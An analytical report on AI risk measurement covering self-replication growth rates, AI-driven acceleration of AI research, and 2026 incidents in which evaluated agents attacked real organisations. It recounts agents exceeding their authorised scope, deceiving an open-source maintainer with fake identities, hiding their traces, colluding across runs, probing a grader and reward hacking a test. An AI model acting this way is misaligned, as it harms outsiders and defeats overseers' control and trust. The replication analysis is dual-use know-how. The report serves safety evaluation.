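Replication has a natural threshold that doesn't depend on any of these baselines. Let R be the average number of further working copies that each copy produces before somebody or something stops it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases. Starting from N copies, the expected number in generation g is

copies in generation g = N × R^g

If R is above 1, the population grows. If R is below 1, it dies out. Starting from 100 copies:

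| R | Copies in the tenth generation | Copies ever made, including the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 500 |
| 1.0 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 619 | no limit |

In reality, the supply of vulnerable machines would eventually run out, so "no limit" means only that the population doesn't die out by itself.

This calculation doesn't include human performance, and the ratio between two values of R is hard to interpret without the values themselves. Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 is a 1.5-fold increase that turns a shrinking population into a growing one. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 is also a 1.5-fold increase, but it only raises the total number of copies ever made from 125 to about 143. A developer that reported only a 1.5-fold improvement at replication would leave out the most important fact, which is whether R had passed 1.

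How fast copies spread depends on both R and the length of a generation. The doubling time is the generation length multiplied by log 2 / log R. With R at 1.2 and one day per generation, the population doubles every 3.8 days. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's expectation that a replicator on household devices might be slow, "with a doubling time of days". Any such doubling time requires R to be above 1.

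Luck also matters while there are few copies. Suppose each copy makes an average of 1.2 further copies (R = 1.2), with the number following a Poisson distribution. A single copy's line would still die out 69% of the time. With ten copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out falls to about 2%. Testers who released one copy in a realistic environment and watched it disappear could not conclude that R was below 1.

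### What it would take to estimate R

In its simplest form,

R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt produces a working copy × days until the copy is stopped

The 2026 experiments mainly measured the middle term, on easy targets. Each copy would need more than five attempts for R to exceed 1 at Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, and about 16 at the 6% rate its descendants achieved on the third server.

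The available figures don't support a reliable estimate of R, because Air and colleagues did not test how easily a copy could find suitable servers. They think this is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. They report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. One attempt an hour for 10 days, with a 19% success rate, would give an R of about 46, but this assumes an endless supply of undefended servers with large graphics processors. If a copy found only one suitable server every 10 days, R would be 0.19.

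The averages from Guan and colleagues' closed network don't give R either. Each outbreak began with one copy and produced an average of 20.4 more, so each copy made an average of 20.4 / 21.4, or 0.95, further copies. But this figure is below 1 for any outbreak on a finite network. Every copy except the original has exactly one parent, so there is always one more copy than offspring. To estimate R, researchers would have to look at the early generations, before the worm began to run out of machines.

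A useful estimate would need at least four measurements:

- how often an agent finds a machine that it can both enter and run on
- how often it succeeds against machines with normal defences
- how long copies last once people start looking for them
- whether copies replicate as well as their parents do.

Surveys of exposed servers could help measure the first without anyone releasing an agent. Evaluators could measure the second and third on isolated networks with real security teams.

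An agent that rents its computers must meet a financial version of the same threshold. Air and colleagues put the cost of the hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. A copy would have to earn that much to keep running, and twice as much to also support one further copy. It would also need a way to pay and, with some providers, proof of identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report on TechCrunch's coverage, describes securing and paying for servers as still a major obstacle in December 2026.

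R also depends on the agent's environment. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same report, thinks unauthorised replication may be more likely where powerful models already have everything they need to run. An agent might have an R well below 1 on the public internet and well above 1 inside an AI company's data centre. A developer using R = 1 as a threshold would therefore have to specify the environment, and a cautious developer would set its limit below 1 to allow for errors in the estimate.

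### From copies to harm

R concerns the number of copies, not what they do. A dozen copies that attacked hospitals could do far more damage than a thousand sitting idle on rented servers. Copies on hijacked machines do some harm just by using them, but the larger danger is what a growing population could do. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes, as well as copies that spend their earnings on improving themselves. In the earlier formula for harm without an attacker, replication increases the number of runs, but the other terms, such as propensity and damage per success, still need separate estimates.

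OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes harm in its definition of "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework lists this as a research category, meaning that OpenAI studies the risk but has not yet set a capability threshold for it. It was previously part of a broader category, Model Autonomy, and OpenAI moved it because it considered the threat model too immature.

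By this definition, an agent whose R was above 1 would not qualify if its copies did only modest damage. The definition covers both delegated attacks and harm an agent causes on its own initiative. But it excludes cases that also use capabilities from OpenAI's tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. Read literally, the definition therefore leaves out agents that spread by hacking, as those in the 2026 experiments did, and OpenAI would have to handle them under its cybersecurity thresholds instead.

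## How is AI's contribution measured as it goes from helping researchers to replacing them?

AI companies also set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. This danger requires no attacker, and the people involved are a company's own researchers doing their ordinary jobs. The fear is that new capabilities and their risks will arrive faster than anyone can test for them or build safeguards.

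For this one risk, companies measure both how much AI helps researchers and how well it works without them. Neither is a measure of uplift in the strict sense, because the ability to improve AI leads to harm only indirectly. But comparing researchers with and without AI has the same form as an uplift study, so AI research shows what happens to that comparison as AI does more of the work.

### Thresholds for help, speed and replacement

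OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a single threshold. Models can reach Critical, or Anthropic's threshold, in either of two ways:

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
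| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | An AI agent does a research scientist's work at a superhuman level | Human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time, for several months running | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic (replacement) | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers | The cost of those staff, within a factor of 5 |
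| Anthropic (speed) | Capabilities improve twice as fast, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The expected pace and the fastest sustained past pace, without significant AI help |

OpenAI's High level is close to an uplift measure, since it compares the same researchers with and without the model. OpenAI requires stronger security at that level, and at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

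AI could greatly speed up research without being able to replace researchers. Suppose AI did 95% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual pace. A 20-week project would take one week, but the models still could not replace the staff. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) similarly objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

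Replacing researchers with AI also matters when it doesn't make research faster, and a company that measured only speed would miss it. When people no longer do the work, they have fewer chances to notice mistakes or sabotage. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be producing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that they could manipulate the evidence.

### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

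Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as achieving in one year what would have taken two at the baseline rate. In its example, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so at double the rate the company would gain 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

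Anthropic cautions that doubling the pace of AI progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out. To extend its example, suppose AI doubled the pace at which methods improved, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, but computing power still grew 3-fold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, which the company used to achieve in a year and a half. Doubling the overall pace would mean an 81-fold gain each year. If computing power grew no faster, methods would have to improve 27-fold a year, three times the old pace. Researchers may have to become more than three times as productive to achieve that, if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if they spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

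OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is much higher. A company progressing at five times the baseline pace in Anthropic's example would gain more than 59,000-fold in a year.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He also assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

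### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure AI's help is a randomised trial. According to Fortune, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers in 2025 and randomly decided which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took about 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Measured by work done per hour, the uplift ratio U was 1 / 1.19, or 0.84.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but concluded in February that it could not trust the results. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made AI look less helpful than it was. For example, if AI doubles the output of half of all developers and raises the output of the rest by 20%, the average gain is 60%. But if everyone in the first group declines to take part, the trial will find a gain of only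 20%.

METR still thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it warns that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) therefore rejects online posts that treat the abandoned trial as showing an 18% productivity gain.

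Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but people have to estimate how they would have worked without it. A survey by METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of what people produced, which can differ widely. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a day, but might never have made the chart without AI. In that case, AI greatly speeds up the task but adds only the value of the chart. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

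### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In late 2026 METR tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

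METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

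The index could mislead in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Both would make the acceleration look too large. The acceleration could also grow if AI takes over more of the research.

A faster pace isn't necessarily due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. With that guess, it is possible to estimate something closer to an uplift ratio. Set the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 2. AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, so without it the company would now be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. Comparing the company with and without AI gives

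2 / 1.2 = 1.7

rather than 2. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3, the same calculation would give 1.2 or 2.1. The before-and-after ratio and the with-and-without ratio are therefore different quantities, although in this case the uncertainty in each is much larger than the gap between them.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a previous model, the estimate was about half that. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, they would be consistent with an overall speed-up of 2, because a company's progress also depends on computing power and on how much the extra work matters.

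METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and learned that most of the acceleration still came from AI assisting people rather than contributing autonomously.

### A threshold met in advance

AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an estimated factor of about 2, very close to the company's own threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

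On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It explained that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The decision was not based on what Anthropic had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

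Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy also allows for this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because, if research is accelerating, a company that waited for a full year of evidence might have two years' worth of new capabilities to deal with by the time it acted. But outsiders can't check a forecast by testing a model, especially when the company has redacted much of the evidence behind it.

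### Comparing AI with the researchers it would replace

Another approach is to give AI and human researchers the same work separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this to measure "experimental taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced AI chip to get the best score they could.

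The participants described each experiment to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which carried it out and reported the results. Participants wrote no code themselves, and all used the same agent, which wasn't told whether it was working for a human or a model, so differences in programming skill could not affect the outcome.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the humans and the models needed to reach the same score:

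compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed about 43% of the expert's computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The comparison favored the human experts in one respect, because the researchers averaged the model's runs but counted only the best human attempt.

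Whether progress has accelerated depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. A measure based only on the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The tasks also had clear scores, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two other models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They didn't test the ability to choose problems worth solving. None of the 540 official model submissions they classified had a major component that was new to the literature, but the human experts didn't produce one either.

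TasteVal can't show how much Opus 5.5 would help a researcher, because the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design their experiments. But its separate scores for people and AI can show whether a company would get more from its chips by letting the model choose the experiments, and at what price. For this part of the job, the model costs well under Anthropic's limit of five times the cost of the staff. The replacement threshold, however, covers all the work of all the researchers.

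Results like these also inform the forecasts that Anthropic's threshold now depends on. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing model of AI progress that estimates, among other things, the probability that improvements in research taste alone could make progress self-sustaining. That probability rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it did on their small tasks.

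### When working without AI is no longer an option

As people do less of the work, "without AI" becomes harder to define. METR's second trial failed because developers would no longer agree to work without AI. In TasteVal, even the human baseline included an AI system that wrote all the code, so the comparison was between two ways of directing an AI agent, not between AI and unaided people.

For a whole company, "without AI" could mean at least two things. Suppose a company has doubled its pace of research with AI. If it lost AI overnight, its staff would be left with a large amount of code that few of them had read, and the pace might drop to half its pre-AI level (an invented figure). The ratio of the pace with AI to the pace without it would then be 2 / 0.5, or 4, which measures the company's dependence on AI. If the company had never adopted AI, it would have hired more engineers instead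 and might now be working at 1.2 times its pre-AI pace (from the calculation above). That ratio would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which measures how much AI has accelerated progress.

Companies can avoid this question by measuring total output, as they do in the speed thresholds. They compare the current pace with a past one, so nobody has to work without AI. They can observe the pace itself, but they still have to decide how much of the change to attribute to AI.

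The other option is to measure what it would cost to replace researchers with AI. If a research staff cost $1 billion a year, Anthropic's replacement threshold would cover models that could do all the same work for up to $5 billion. This method also avoids a trial without AI, but it works only while there are people to compare the models with. Once a company had replaced its researchers, it would have to estimate their salaries and output too, and could directly measure only total output.

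### Can a whole company still have uplift?

One could object that it still makes sense to compare a company's progress with and without AI, even if the company no longer employs any researchers. The company is still an actor, and its progress without AI would not be zero, because companies were improving their models before AI could help much. The ratio is therefore finite, unlike the ratio for harm that agents initiate, which has no baseline to divide by. People also still use such ratios. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later.

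The objection is right that speed-up remains meaningful for an organisation, but nobody can measure it by experiment. For Anthropic, that would require a second copy of the company working without AI for a year as a control group. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had access to all the redacted data and still wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. A company's past also becomes a less reliable guide to what it would be doing now without AI the longer it has worked with AI.

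Like other uplift ratios, a speed-up leaves out the starting level, so it doesn't show the actual pace that safeguards have to keep up with. If AI raises one company's yearly gain from 9-fold to 81-fold and another's from 3-fold to 9-fold, both have a speed-up of 2, but the second is now only as fast as the first was without AI.

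## What did agents that attacked real systems unasked show about the tests?

The measures discussed so far describe what AI systems can do, or how much they add to what people can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI provided evidence of what agents do unasked. Each disclosed that agents given hacking exercises during security tests had attacked real companies or people whom nobody had meant them to target. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", because the agents fulfil a request in a way that nobody wanted.

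### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It asked each agent to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also tried to persuade other people to run malicious code. TechSpot reports that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing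 to a Danish-speaking maintainer. GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server online and broke into an account that another AI agent had created.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

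All of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs belong to Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The confidence intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Because the nine runs influenced one another, they are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be, and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

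### Why the rate was so high

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Some of its task prompts were faulty and misled agents into believing that they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

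The faulty prompts can't fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Comparing how often it occurred with faulty and correct prompts would show how much difference the faulty prompts made.

AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its analysis so far has had mixed results. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

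Evaluators use permissive settings like these to find out the most a model can do. But open internet access also gives an agent more opportunities to harm outsiders, and a nearly impossible task gives it more reason to take them. Mythos 5's rate in ordinary use could therefore be far lower than the 21% measured in a permissive test of ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident earlier that month was much larger. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw per task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research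 model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an environment used by a customer of the cloud company Modal, an account on another service, and OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

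METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that grader worked, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for test answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

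Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so one of these was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one of the rest.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to reach its goal. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

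The share of agents that joined this attack depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 700 attackers were at most 7% of the total. Many of those agents never found the board, with its tools and willing partners. Some of the 90% may also have joined because others had, as Vaid's experiments on cheating would suggest.

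### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone there knew which model was responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already revoked them.

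OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

Hugging Face's response was conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Fortune reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

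METR had independent access to the records, but its review has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. For the analysis, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have given too charitable a picture. The researchers also could not rerun the research model to measure how often it would behave the same way.

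### Did the agents know it was real?

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and the company later found a fourth. In each case the agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

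SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the first search covered 141,006 runs and found six with unauthorised access, or about 1 in 23,500. METR (2026) reported in August that the first scan of its own evaluations found no agents hacking outsiders. Such attacks were rare across all testing, but the average rate is a poor measure of how inclined agents are to attack, because many runs may have given the agent no opportunity or no reason to do so.

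Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the exercise could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in this simulation.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because its models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence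 selectively in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

Other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit its task eight times before it attacked anyone, but had no way to quit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Simple changes, such as clear limits on permitted targets and a way to quit, might therefore prevent some of these failures.

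A model's beliefs also affect how to interpret simulated tests. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulations, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, but the simulations alone can't show whether they acted on a correct judgement that nobody would get hurt or on the same bias that Mythos 5 showed on the real internet.

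### More capable, less inclined

OpenAI built a follow-up test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests. The newer Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

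Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that it turned software flaws into working attacks far more often, using far fewer output tokens, and placed Astra in its highest risk category for cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, Astra completed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Capability therefore rose while measured propensity fell, so whether Astra looks more dangerous or safer than its predecessor depends on which of the two is used to judge it.

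Estimating harm requires knowing both a model's propensity (how often it attempts attacks) and its capability (how often those attempts succeed). Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds in 10% of the attacks it attempts and Astra in 60% (invented figures). If GPT-5.6 Sol attempts an attack in 56% of runs, it succeeds in 5.6% of runs. Astra would cause fewer successful attacks if it attempted them in less than about 9.3% of runs, because 60% of 9.3% is also about 5.6%. The more capable a model is, the lower its propensity has to be to keep harm constant, and the more tests it takes to show that its propensity is low enough. Seeing no attempts isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because a limited number of tests can miss rare attempts.

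There are other reasons not to treat Astra's zero as a fixed property of the model. OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and in the same period it trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope. A model can improve on the behaviour its developer targeted without improving as much in situations nobody anticipated. Axios reports that during the July incident, an internal model from the same family as Astra found a signing key that other agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

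Measured propensity also varies widely between tests of the same model:

| Model | Test | Share of runs with an unsanctioned or harmful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's cyber ranges | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's decoy targets | 56% |
| Astra | OpenAI's decoy targets | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | AISI's cyber ranges | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's simulated incident | about 80% |
| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Anthropic's simulated incident | about 30% |

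GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly 20 times as high in OpenAI's test as in AISI's. The two tests used different definitions, and OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest tasks and put targets within reach. Models can be compared within a test, as with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 56% and the 80% can't show whether OpenAI's model or Anthropic's is more inclined to attack.

Developers also have to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether the environment was real. It has since added such a test but expects other gaps remain.

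### Were these attacks without an attacker?

Some researchers doubt that these cases show agents acting on their own initiative. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. People had built these agents to find software exploits and placed them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" may obscure those human decisions. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

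Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He adds that AI companies still can't prevent such behaviour, despite multibillion-dollar incentives to do so.

The disagreement is partly about what the testers asked for. They wanted the agents to hack, but only certain targets. If a company hires a security consultant to break into its own network, and the consultant gets stuck and breaks into a supplier's instead, the company asked for hacking but not for that attack. It may have been careless in its instructions or supervision, but it wasn't the attacker. Similarly, switching off an agent's safeguards makes harm more likely, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the harm.

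The Hugging Face attack fits this comparison best, because the instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one program and some agents recognised that they were going further. AISI had not forbidden its agents to deceive real people, but the agents didn't need to do so to solve a simulated network. The Opus 4.7 case is the most doubtful. Its testers had told it to attack a company with a certain name, and it attacked a real company with that name. The incident therefore resembles a delegated attack that hit the wrong victim, although nobody wanted the real company to be harmed.

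These are therefore mostly cases of agent-initiated harm in the sense used here. An uplift study would have to measure how well OpenAI's testers could have attacked Hugging Face without the agents, but the testers weren't trying to attack it. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI also treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm.

Even if the testers weren't attackers, they are still responsible for what their agents did. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents began in different ways: OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and that people have to take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks. Ilia Kolochenko,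 a lawyer quoted by SC Media, warns that a victim's criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate an AI company.

Mitchell's objection is stronger as a warning against generalising. Every confirmed attack on an outsider began with a hacking exercise, so the rates measured so far are weak evidence about agents that book travel or write reports. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to behave this way unless someone has told it to conduct a cyberattack, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

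But agents have also hacked during ordinary programming tasks. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had exploited a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward for it. The agent attacked only its own test and harmed no outsiders, but the reward could have made later versions of the model more likely to do the same.

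## Which existing thresholds apply when there is no attacker?

AI companies had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities well before agents attacked real systems in the summer of 2026. Some cover the help a model gives a person, so an evaluator has to show that people could do more harm with the model than without it. Others cover what a system can do on its own. A threshold could also cover how a system behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

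The table gives the deciding words for weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned systems in policies that OpenAI published in April 2025, Google in April 2026 and Anthropic in July 2026:

| Threshold | Deciding words | What a model must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Help novices |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "enable an expert", or "without human intervention" | Help an expert, or do the work alone |
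| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Automate attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "without human intervention", or "given only a high level desired goal" | Do the work alone |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | Help people with basic training |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Replace one expert on a human team |
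| Anthropic, misaligned systems | "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Be able to commit sabotage, and be in a position to |
| Google, weapons and cyber | "uplift" | Help attackers |
| Google, stealth | "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Be able to evade oversight |

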